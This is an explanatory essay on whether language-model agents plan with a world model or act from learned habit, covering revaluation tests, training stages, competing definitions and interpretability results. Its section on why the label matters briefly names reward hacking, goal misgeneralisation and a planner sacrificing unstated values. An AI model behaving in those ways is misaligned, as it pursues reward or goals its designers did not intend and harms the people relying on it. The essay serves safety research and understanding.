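# Are language-model agents model-based or model-free, and what does the answer imply about their risk?

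## Background: planning with a model and acting from habit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behavior to increase its total reward over time. Model-based methods plan using a world model, meaning anything that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation. They compute the consequences of several actions, compare them and take the best action. Model-free methods don't use a world model and improve by trial and error instead. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe trial-and-error learning as almost the opposite of planning, but add that modern systems fill the whole range between the two.

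A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions to complete a task. It might run a command on a computer, read the output, edit a file and run the command again. It is hard to say whether such an agent plans with a model or acts from something closer to habit, because its makers used neither of the textbook training methods. They first trained it to predict enormous amounts of text, without any reward, and added reinforcement learning late in training. Whether it plans matters for safety because some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend on the AI being a planner, and others on it being a set of learned habits.

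### Six rooms and two chests

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) includes a small puzzle that illustrates the difference between planning with a model and acting from habit. A lobby has two doors, one to room 1 and one to room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. A visitor walks both routes, returns to the lobby and has to choose a door.

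The basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies directly:

- A *state* is the situation the agent is in: the lobby, or one of the rooms.
- An *action* is something it can do there, such as taking the door to room 2.
- A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. Researchers write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the puzzle every such probability is 0 or 1.
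- The *reward* is the number that arrives at each step: 10 or 50 at the chests, and 0 everywhere else.
- A *policy* is a mapping from what the agent observes to the action it takes, for example "in the lobby, take room 2".
- The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Stepping into room 2 pays nothing, yet its value from the lobby is 50, because of what lies further along.

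Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two doors would be worth 8.1 and 40.5. The choice would stay the same, so the example leaves out discounting.

A habitual agent keeps two numbers for the lobby, one per door. After each walk it updates the number for the door it chose, moving it a fraction α of the way towards the dollars it collected: new value = old value + α × (dollars − old value). After enough walks the numbers settle at 10 and 50. These are cached values, meaning they are worked out in advance, and the agent can act on them without remembering where any door leads. (A still simpler habitual agent would store only the policy.) A planner instead stores the floor plan and the contents of the chests. In the lobby, it follows each route in its model, adds up the dollars and picks the route with the larger total.

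Both agents go into room 2, so their choices alone don't show which agent is which. In their follow-up, Momennejad and colleagues then swap where the doors in rooms 3 and 4 lead. The visitor starts in room 3 and finds that its door now leads to room 6, then starts in room 4 and finds that its door now leads to room 5.

| Door from the lobby | Route before the swap | Cached value | Route after the swap | Dollars after the swap |
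| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room 1 | 1 → 3 → 5 | 10 | 1 → 3 → 6 | 50 |
| Room 2 | 2 → 4 → 6 | 50 | 2 → 4 → 5 | 10 |

Back in the lobby, the habitual agent still has its stored values of 10 and 50. It may have learned something about room 3, but it has not updated its values for the lobby because it has made no choice there since the swap. It picks room 2 and gets 10 dollars. The planner corrects two entries in its floor plan, recomputes and picks room 1.

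The habit can take a long time to correct. With α at one half, repeated visits to room 2 bring its value down from 50 to 30, 20, 15 and so on, approaching 10 but staying above it. The outdated value for room 1 is exactly 10, so an agent that always takes the door with the higher value will never try room 1 again. It needs some exploration, meaning that it occasionally takes an action other than the one with the highest value. If it tries room 1 after two disappointing visits to room 2, the value of room 1 rises from 10 to 30. That is higher than room 2's 20, so the agent now prefers room 1. Sutton and Barto note that a model-free agent has to return to a state, act from it, possibly many times, and experience the consequences before its behaviour there changes. Planning avoids this but requires more computation for every decision, and a wrong floor plan leads to a wrong choice.

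A revaluation test changes a reward or a path after learning to see whether behaviour adjusts without new trial and error. The door swap changes the path. In a variant that changes the reward, the doors stay the same but the chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars. The design comes from experiments on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences again, with either the rewards or the last stimuli swapped, and chose between the two starting points. Momennejad and colleagues turned such experiments into text to test eight language models, which did well only on the simpler tasks.

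### From mazes to levers

The two agents correspond to two sides of an old dispute in psychology. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theory held that a rat in a maze learns links between stimuli and responses. These links were often compared to the connections in a telephone switchboard (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map. Supporting evidence came from rats that had explored a maze without finding food and, once food appeared, quickly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. Later experimenters used levers instead of mazes. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, removed the lever, and gave some of the rats pellets followed by injections that made them ill. When the lever was returned but no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed less from the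 start, although pressing had never been followed by illness. Adams (1982) found the same effect after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 the rats kept pressing despite the illness. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. Habit is behaviour that past reward has reinforced and that continues whatever the outcome is now worth. Computational researchers later identified goal-directed control with model-based methods and habit with model-free ones. Some psychologists dispute the cognitive interpretation of the lever experiments, but Sutton and Barto report that it is widely accepted.

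The overtrained rats also show that one animal can both plan and act from habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that a planning process and a habitual process run in parallel, and that the more reliable one controls behavior. Planning is in control early on, because short-range predictions become accurate after little experience. Habit takes over with practice, because the cached values become reliable while planning still suffers from errors in the model and from the shortcuts that keep its computation manageable. A language-model agent could likewise plan on one task and act from habit on another, so the question of whether it is model-based or model-free need not have a single answer.

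### How developers make a language-model agent

In pretraining, the first stage, developers cut a very large amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from those before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum, over all positions in the text, of log P(token | preceding tokens). The Chinese company DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens of text and images for a recent model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). In reinforcement learning terms, pretraining is behaviour cloning, or learning to act by copying recorded behaviour (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). But text also records what happened after people acted. A network that predicts a bug report has to predict both the command someone typed and the error message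 that came back, so the same training could produce something like a policy and something like a world model.

Ordinary text contains almost no examples of software agents at work, so many developers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one such stage at the chip maker NVIDIA. It used up to 500 billion tokens, mostly code repositories and records of code changes, with recorded agent runs making up about a tenth. The developers trained the network to produce the agent's text and commands in these runs, but excluded the computer's replies from the objective because training on the replies made the finished agent worse. The network therefore learned from the runs what to do next, but got no direct practice in predicting what the environment would do. Raw system logs,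 about one per cent of the mixture, provided a little of that practice.

Fine-tuning on examples comes next. The data are pairs of a prompt and a good response, and the objective is the same log-probability, computed only over the response tokens. The examples may come from people or from other models.

In reinforcement learning from preferences, people or AI systems compare responses, and a separate network learns to score responses as those judges would. The language model then trains to produce responses that score well. Zhang and colleagues point out that this uses little of reinforcement learning, since the prompt is the only state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends. In the lobby example, there would be a chest directly behind each door.

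Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the model for the checked result of an attempt, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to a mathematics problem is right. An agent's attempt can take many steps. Zhang and colleagues formalise such an attempt as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. For a coding agent, the state is everything on the machine, the observation is what the terminal printed, and an action is either plain text or a tool call. Most of the reward comes at the end, sometimes with smaller amounts for progress along the way, and training aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards over the whole attempt.

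During training, the model makes several attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score. The algorithm then raises the probability of the actions in attempts that beat the baseline and lowers it for the rest. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using for mathematics, coding and agent tasks, uses the group's average score as the baseline. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25 (before a rescaling step that some versions add). No term in this calculation predicts what a command will do to the machine, so the learning is model-free by Sutton and Barto's definition, as it is for the habitual agent in the lobby. But this learning rule only adjusts the network, which could still compute consequences internally when it chooses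 a command.

In practice, developers reorder and repeat these stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1, the model that made this kind of training famous, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on its own best outputs and then reinforcement learning again. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes training on reasoning tasks first, then agent tasks, then general behaviour. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each domain, then trained a single model to match them all. The general recipe has become routine. DeepSeek reports no new algorithm after pretraining for V4.1-Flash and attributes the substantive changes to the automated production of data, tasks and training environments.

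The trained model still only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the program around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls a harness. The scaffold writes the prompt, sends it to the model, finds the tool call in the reply, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. It repeats this until the task is done. A scaffold can also include a planning step. For example, it could prompt the model to predict the results of three commands, compare the predictions and run only the command with the best predicted result. The whole system would then plan, whether or not the network plans by itself.

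### Why the label matters

One family of risk arguments concerns an agent that has an objective and searches for whatever achieves it. In the lobby, such an agent could use a new door as soon as it saw it, without practice. If its objective leaves out something people care about, it may sacrifice that thing through actions it never took in training, so a long record of good behaviour would provide only limited reassurance.

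The other family describes a policy shaped by past reward, and the worry is what training reinforced. The agent may have learned to earn reward in a way its designers did not intend (reward hacking). Or it may stay capable in a new situation while pursuing a goal they did not intend (goal misgeneralisation). Someone worried about a planner would therefore look for evidence of its objective and what it can predict, while someone worried about a habit would study which behaviour earned reward and where use differs from training.

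A tempting way to answer the question is to sort agents into those that plan and those that act from habit, and to assign each group its own dangers. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, explores the link between pursuing a goal and planning with a model, starting from Sutton and Barto's chapter on psychology. It quotes an example from the researcher Rohin Shah that shows why the link attracts people. Two programs play noughts and crosses, one by searching through possible future moves and the other by looking up each move in a giant table. They play identically, but only the searching program seems to be driven by a goal.

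A commenter on the post objects that powerful model-free systems usually look goal-directed too, citing OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its tree search switched off. I think the objection is right about behaviour, because a system can pursue victory persistently and competently across many situations even if nobody gave it a world model to search. Language-model agents are even harder to classify, since pretraining may have given the network predictions about the world that later, model-free training could use.

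## Four definitions of "model-based" and their verdicts

People who call a system model-based can mean any of four things: that its developers used a world model to train it, that it searches through predicted consequences before it acts, that its network contains a representation of the world, or that its behaviour adjusts at once when the world changes. Each of the two visitors in the lobby keeps the same label under all four definitions, but the labels for language models and AlphaZero depend on which definition is used.

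### Definition by training algorithm

Sutton and Barto define a world model as anything an agent can use to predict the next state and reward from its current state and action. They define planning as any computation that takes such a model as input and produces or improves a policy, and they call methods that use both model-based. If we apply this definition only to training, an agent is model-based if its learning algorithm used a model's predictions at any point.

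Dyna, an influential design that Sutton published in 1991, learns from both real and simulated steps. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its action values and records what happened in a table. It then simulates steps by picking recorded ones at random and updating its values as if it had just taken them again. In a small maze, Sutton and Barto's agent needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route without simulated steps. It needed about five attempts with five simulated steps for every real one, and three attempts with 50.

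When the trained Dyna agent acts, however, it only looks up the largest stored value, as the habitual visitor does. Sutton and Barto call the planning Dyna does during training background planning. They contrast it with decision-time planning, which begins when the agent reaches a state and ends with the choice of one action. So the training algorithm can be model-based even if the finished agent doesn't plan when it acts.

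### Definition by computation at decision time

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimisation by what happens at the moment of choice. Direct optimisation searches for a solution to each new case when it arises. Amortised optimisation applies a function learned from earlier solutions, so the computation used to find those solutions is spread over many later uses.

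Millidge writes the two objectives for statistical inference, where the task is to find parameters θ that explain a data point x:

- Direct: θ* = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]. KL measures how far the estimated distribution q is from the target distribution p, and "argmin" picks the θ that makes this distance smallest.
- Amortised: φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(θ*, f_φ(x)) over a dataset of data points x and their solutions θ*. Here f_φ is a network with weights φ, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

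For an agent in state s, the corresponding pair is:

- Direct: a = argmax over a of J(s, a), where J(s, a) is the total reward the agent predicts if it takes action a.
- Amortised: a = f_φ*(s), where training has already chosen φ* to make f_φ match good actions on earlier cases.

In the lobby, the direct optimiser computes J = 10 for room 1 and J = 50 for room 2, then chooses room 2. To build an amortised optimiser, someone could find the best door in each of thousands of buildings with different floor plans, then train a network to predict the best door from the floor plan. In a new building, the network would output a door in one pass, without comparing routes. Reinforcement learning usually has no such list of solutions, so it uses substitutes, such as making actions more likely after they have led to high reward.

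A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post, objects that a language model set to output its most probable token also takes an argmax. That is true, but so does the habitual visitor, who picks the larger of two numbers. The language model compares probabilities it has just produced, without predicting what would follow from choosing each token.

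Millidge says that direct and amortised optimisation are closely related to model-based and model-free methods, respectively. The match is loose, since the Dyna agent learned with a model but acts by lookup. The word "direct" also has different meanings across the literature. Millidge uses it for the optimiser that plans, while Sutton and Barto use "direct reinforcement learning" for learning straight from real experience, and *Agentic Large Language Models* treats that term as another name for model-free learning.

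### Definition by what the network represents

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model by the network's internal workings rather than its behaviour. For example, a network might read a written log of a visit to the six rooms and predict the visitor's next move. The building, with the visitor in it, is the world W. An observation function α turns the state of the world into the log. The network's early layers f₁ turn the log into internal activations, and its later layers f₂ turn the activations into a prediction.

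The network contains a world model M (here, the visitor's current room) if some simple function g can read the room off the activations. Formally, g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the world, where φ is an equally simple description of which room the visitor is in. Researchers usually restrict g to linear functions, and approximate equality is enough. Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

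- The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could read the room straight off the text. If every line of the log ended with the room number, finding that number inside the network would show very little.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read the room off the output.
- It is *causal* if changing it inside the network changes some aspect of the output in the way M predicts.

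Their example of a causal model is a single neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the activation at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

This definition leaves out the effects of actions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It covers the agent's location on the floor plan but not the doors. A habitual agent that reads only logs could also use a representation of its location, because it has to work out which room it is in before it can apply its habit for that room. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also requires the model to capture how the environment changes over time and how that change depends on the agent's actions. A planner needs this second kind of model.

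Li and colleagues are also stricter than Sutton and Barto about lookup tables. A program could use a giant table to predict every next position in noughts and crosses. Sutton and Barto would count the table as a model because an agent could use it to make predictions, but Li and colleagues say it would be unhelpful to call it one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" still lacks a precise definition.

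### Definition by behaviour after a change

The behavioural definition relies on revaluation tests like the door swap. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains these tests using the two functions that define a decision problem. Reward revaluation changes the reward function R(s, a) somewhere. Transition revaluation changes the transition function P(s′ | s, a), for example by putting a barrier across the shortest path in a maze. The agent experiences the change only where it happens and then returns to the start, where the experimenters observe its first choice.

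As in the lobby example, an agent that computes values from R and P passes, and an agent with cached values fails. Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, unrelated to learning speed. In their simulations, bad settings could make a capable algorithm fail a test, but no settings let an incapable one pass.

That holds for the algorithms they simulated, but in general an agent can pass without planning. In the discussion under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Rohin Shah brings up a program that solves mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. If a barrier closes one route through a maze of the right type, the program will still reach the exit by another, though it has no model of anything. The amortised network trained on thousands of floor plans would also pass if somebody gave it the new floor plan.

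This matters for language models because experimenters usually describe the change in the prompt. The network's weights stay the same, but its input now contains the new layout. A correct answer then rules out a fixed habit for this lobby, but it could still come from a general, amortised skill at answering questions about floor plans. The difficulty also arises outside language models. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* warns that current experiments sometimes fail to show how far an agent relies on either strategy.

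### The verdicts

Eight cases show where the definitions disagree. A base model has had only pretraining. A chat model has also been fine-tuned on examples and preferences. A reasoning model has had outcome-based reinforcement learning and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The scaffold in the table uses a language model to predict the results of several actions, then takes the most promising one. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, searches a tree of possible moves, and trains its network to predict the moves selected by the search and the winner of the game. Its successor, MuZero, also searches but must learn its own model of the game.

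| System | World model used in training? | Search at decision time? | World model inside the network? | Adjusts to a change without practice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | No, and no reward either | No | In some domains | Needs testing |
| Chat model | Usually called model-free, but arguable | No | In some domains | Needs testing |
| Reasoning model | No | Sometimes, in its written reasoning | In some domains | Needs testing |
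| Scaffold with simulated outcomes | No, the search trains nothing | Yes | In some domains | Yes, if its predictions take in the change |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the board is already in the input | As far as the search reaches |
| AlphaZero without search | Yes | No | Unclear, for the same reason | No |
| MuZero | Yes, a learned one | Yes | Not guaranteed | As far as the search reaches, once its model has relearned |
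| Human | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Often, with more trouble over changed paths |

The definitions conflict most sharply over AlphaZero without its search. Shah calls it model-free, which is right about how it picks a move. But its training depended on a search through the exact rules of the game, so by the training definition it is as model-based as a system can be. If its developers reversed the reward so that the checkmated player wins, the network on its own would keep playing for the old goal. With the search on and the new rule in place, the program would score every finished game in its tree correctly and play the last few moves well. Earlier in the game, the tree stops before anyone has won, so the program relies on the network's estimates, which still reflect the old reward. MuZero would have the same limitation, and it would also have to play some games to correct its model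 first, because nobody can give it the new rule directly.

The search-based scaffold is the reverse case. Its designers would readily call it model-based, yet the search changes no weights, and the language model inside it may never have trained with a world model. Sutton and Barto's full definition covers the scaffold because it includes planning at decision time. They remark that people don't ordinarily think of such simulate-and-choose methods as learning algorithms, since they keep no long-term memory of values. Only the narrower question of whether training used a world model could give the odd answer that the scaffold isn't model-based.

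For Sutton and Barto, a model predicts rewards as well as states. In reinforcement learning from preferences, a chat model learns from simulated reward, because another network predicts people's judgements. Most researchers would call this training model-free, but it resembles Dyna more than that label suggests. In outcome-based training, the reward isn't simulated when the program's tests actually run. On this reading, developers who moved from preferences to checked outcomes made their training less model-based, even though the resulting models reason at much greater length.

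Another reason reasoning models are hard to classify is that they may plan for one decision and not for the next. The summary of Millidge's post lists GPT models as amortised, since each token comes from a single pass through the network. But a footnote adds that prompting a model to think step by step seems to bring out a very basic form of direct optimisation. For example, a coding agent might write that deleting a file would break the tests and renaming it would not, and then rename the file. If that comparison determined its choice, the agent was planning in the ordinary sense, because it predicted the consequences of two actions and compared them. On the next task, the same agent might run the first command it generates. The decision-time definition is therefore easier to apply to single decisions than to models. A network might also search within a single pass, without writing anything,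 but testing this requires experiments on trained networks.

The evidence about what networks represent is patchy. Li and colleagues discuss a 2021 experiment in which a fine-tuned language model read descriptions of actions in a small, constrained domain, and its activations tracked the resulting state of that domain. Nobody had shown that this representation played any role in handling text on other subjects. Li and colleagues call it a local world model and speculate that general-purpose systems will contain nothing broader. They also mention a network trained on Othello that contains a model of the board but still relies on various brittle heuristics. AlphaZero's network takes the board position as input, so a representation of the board inside it wouldn't meet their condition that the model is learned, though other representations in it could. MuZero has a component commonly called a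 model, but Li and colleagues point out that such components needn't contain a world model in their sense.

Humans both plan and act from habit. Millidge notes that people rely on amortised responses in familiar tasks or under heavy mental load, and plan when a task is new and they can concentrate. Li and colleagues' example of a representation is the place and grid cells that help rats navigate, and few people doubt that humans have maps too. People still don't pass every revaluation test equally well, probably because of an algorithm that has made it hard to separate model-based from model-free since the 1990s.

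### Storing where one will end up

The successor representation stores, for each state, how often the agent expects to visit every other state from there. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993. Russek and colleagues write it as a matrix:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, so M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), the sum over all states s′ of these expected visits multiplied by the reward for each visit.

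In the six rooms, again without discounting, the row for room 1 has a 1 under rooms 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 elsewhere. The row for room 2 has a 1 under rooms 2, 4 and 6. With 10 dollars in room 5 and 50 in room 6, room 1 has a value of 10 and room 2 has a value of 50, so the visitor picks room 2.

After the contents of the two chests are swapped, the visitor finds 50 dollars in room 5 and 10 in room 6, and corrects two entries in R. The rows of M are still right, so the values become 50 for room 1 and 10 for room 2. Back in the lobby, the visitor picks room 1 without practice, as a planner would.

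Swap the doors instead, and leave the chests alone. The visitor's walks from rooms 3 and 4 correct the rows for those two rooms. But the row for room 1 still has a 1 under room 5, because the learning rule changes a row only when the agent leaves that state:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α · [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 under s and zeros elsewhere. The values in the lobby are still 10 and 50, so the visitor walks into room 2 and finds 10 dollars. Further visits lower the value of room 2 only gradually, as they did for the habitual visitor.

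| Change | Best door | Habit | Successor representation | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chests swapped | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 1 | Room 1 |
| Doors swapped | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 1 |

The four definitions disagree about this agent. It learns M by the same kind of update that model-free methods use for values, and never estimates where a single step leads. But Russek and colleagues say the method is "arguably not really model-free", since M is a sort of long-run model of transitions. At decision time the agent multiplies and adds, with no search. It does represent something about the future. In behaviour, it passes the revaluation test that only moves rewards but fails the other, so passing the first test can't establish that an agent plans.

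Russek and colleagues also describe an agent that fixes this problem. It learns single-step transitions and, before each decision, uses them to recompute M as (I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and T holds the probabilities of moving between states. The visitor would then notice that room 1 now leads to room 6. But the probabilities in T hold only if the agent keeps choosing as it has in the past, so this agent isn't quite a full planner either.

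Humans show some of the same weakness. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that behaviour based on the successor representation has difficulty adapting when transitions change, and that experiments have found this difficulty in people. A language model could plausibly acquire something similar from text by learning which endings tend to follow which openings without learning the steps in between. It would then appear to plan only as long as those steps stayed the same.

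### When the next state is just more text

To apply these definitions to a language model, we have to specify its states and actions. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The next state is that text with the new token added, so the transition function is deterministic and known exactly.

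If having a correct transition model were enough, every language model that only writes text would be model-based, and so would a program that typed random letters, so this definition is too broad. The transition rule for text is still useful for search, since a scaffold can write eight continuations of a proof, score them and keep the best. The transition rules of chess also fit on a page, and AlphaZero searches with them very effectively. Whether a text or chess system counts as model-based depends on whether some part of it compares the consequences of different actions. In the proof example, the hard part is telling which continuations lead to a correct proof.

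Tools make an agent's next state harder to predict. When an agent writes a command and runs it, the next state contains the command plus whatever the computer prints, which depends on files the agent may never have opened. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review, uses the term "text world model" for a model that predicts the next web page, terminal output or user reply from a state and a candidate action. It also describes many current agents as largely reactive, going from observation to action without an explicit model of how the environment works. An agent could therefore, with the same weights, have a perfect transition model when it writes an essay and a poor one when it installs software.

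### One network in three roles

Textbook reinforcement learning puts the policy inside the agent, and the reward and transitions outside it. Xu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model can be read as all three. It is a policy because it gives a probability π(a | s) for each possible next token. It supplies transitions because it can simulate whole episodes by continuing any prompt. It also supplies a reward function if we define a token's reward as the log of its probability, R(s, a) = log π(a | s).

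They use this to merge two stages of fine-tuning. Standard preference training fits a reward predictor and then adjusts the policy to score well. In their method the reward is the policy's log-probability, so fitting the reward also adjusts the policy. In a toy example with one prompt and two possible responses, the pretrained model gives one response a probability of 0.77, while people prefer it two thirds of the time. Training on comparisons moves that probability towards 0.67, matching the split in people's preferences. A simplified version of the standard method instead pushes the model towards giving the more popular response nearly every time.

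The argument is mathematically valid, but it shows less about world models than it may seem to. Its transition function trivially appends a token, and its reward measures the probability the network assigns to a text, which may have nothing to do with whether a command succeeds. Its lesson for agents is that an observer can't identify the network's current role by looking for a boundary between parts. The same weights can propose a command, which is a policy's job, and predict its output, which is a world model's.

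Some developers now deliberately train one language model as both the policy and the world model. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this, and rewards the model when its prediction of the next state matches the real one in meaning, even if the wording differs. If such training improves the agent's choices only through the shared weights, and the agent never consults a prediction before acting, the training definition does not clearly classify the agent, because a world model contributed to learning but was not used for planning.

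### The dispute over the label

AI risk researchers disagree about whether to call language models model-based or model-free, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, classifies systems by their training algorithm. The methods that fine-tune language models reinforce whatever preceded a high reward, without consulting a model of the environment, so by his definition the resulting systems are model-free.

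Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, believes that language models trained in the usual way on the usual data are model-based, even before any reinforcement learning. He holds that the label of the training algorithm is little guide to whether a network is model-based, since model-free training can produce a network that plans, and a planner's decisions can be distilled into a habit that takes little computation. The result depends on the data, the amount of computation and the size of the network. Text contains many examples of people modelling their world, and a large enough network learns to imitate them. The same training on randomly generated strings would not produce a model-based network.

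Turner and Branwen could agree on every fact about how developers train a model and still give it opposite labels. Their disagreement would be substantive only if they predicted different behaviour from the model, for example after a change that training never covered. Branwen's position is more open to doubt because it depends on what the network computes, and even large amounts of suitable data don't guarantee that the network computes consequences.

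Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who now writes about AI alignment, accepts Turner's usage but finds the term unclear outside classic reinforcement learning. He suggests discussing directly which properties of a model lead to which behaviour. Shah sees a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition, with no clear place to divide it. AlphaZero partly fits this view, since its operators can set it to examine no future positions, ten, or many thousands. The successor representation is harder to place on a single spectrum, because it does as well as a planner when the chests move but no better than a habit when the doors move. Herd's suggestion handles this case more easily, because one can say which changes the agent adjusts to and which require relearning.

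## Planning learned inside systems trained without a model

Branwen's view that model-free training can produce a planner is easier to test than the dispute over labels is to settle, because researchers can look inside trained networks. Such training could produce a planner because a model-free learning rule strengthens whatever computation preceded a high reward, without restricting what that computation does. A network trained in a single building can memorise the best door. If every attempt takes place in a new building, there are too many floor plans to memorise, and a network that works out where the doors lead will collect more money than one that guesses. Training will then strengthen the computation that works this out, provided the network has the capacity for it.

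### Two networks and a two-armed bandit

Branwen's example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0. He imagines training two networks on it with REINFORCE, a model-free rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

One network takes no input and only outputs a choice between two arms. The left arm gives the reward, so training pushes the network towards always pulling left. Training then stops, and the reward moves to the right arm. The network keeps pulling left because nothing it computes depends on what just happened. If training resumes, the network slowly unlearns its preference for the left arm, and it adapts just as slowly the next time the reward moves.

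The other network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it receives its reward history. After a swap, it pulls the old arm a few times, say five, gets nothing and abruptly changes arms, even though its weights stay frozen throughout.

A short calculation shows how a number like five could arise. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the bad arm 25%, and there is a 1% chance that the arms have just swapped. The odds of a swap then start at 1 to 99. A pull without a reward is three times as likely on the bad arm, so each consecutive failure triples those odds. After four failures they are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. After five they are 243 to 99, or 71%, so an agent that maximises expected reward changes arms.

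Branwen concludes that the network has learned a model-based algorithm from the model-free rule, one equivalent to a Bayesian model of the bandit. The behaviour alone doesn't establish that. He points out that a line of code could replace the network by adding up past rewards and changing arms when the total is too low, and he calls that line model-free. The network may have learned only such a count. It also needed five failures before switching arms, while a revaluation test allows no new trial and error. A network with an extra input showing which arm pays could switch without failing, but that would require only a fixed link from the input to the choice.

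The example does show that a policy with frozen weights can adapt. A language-model agent can adapt in a similar way to the recurrent network, because the commands it has tried and the errors they produced stay in its prompt. It can give up on a failing approach without further training.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever method trained it. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent is a deterministic policy, which chooses each action from the goal and the history so far.

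A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach room 3, then room 6", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent may fail sometimes, but on every goal up to depth n its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. Someone who only sets goals and watches the agent's choices can then estimate every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

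√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a door in the lobby sticks and opens on 70% of attempts. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most k times in ten attempts, or if it presses a blue button and the door opens more than k times. With k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a perfect agent presses blue. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses red. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door's probability is near 0.7 without watching the door or looking inside the agent. For this door, the method's error is at most 0.065 with a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, and at most 0.092 if the agent has only half the best possible success rate.

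Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, because only goals that take several steps make a world model necessary. If every goal concerns only the state immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal even though its choices put no useful bound on any transition probability.

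Model-free training may well produce a general agent, although the heading "No model-free path to general agents" in Richens and colleagues' paper could be read as denying this. Their theorem implies that the resulting policy would contain an accurate model of the environment. They say they proved that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet their conditions, and an experimenter could recover a model of the environment from it, but an agent using the table would only look up actions, without comparing alternatives.

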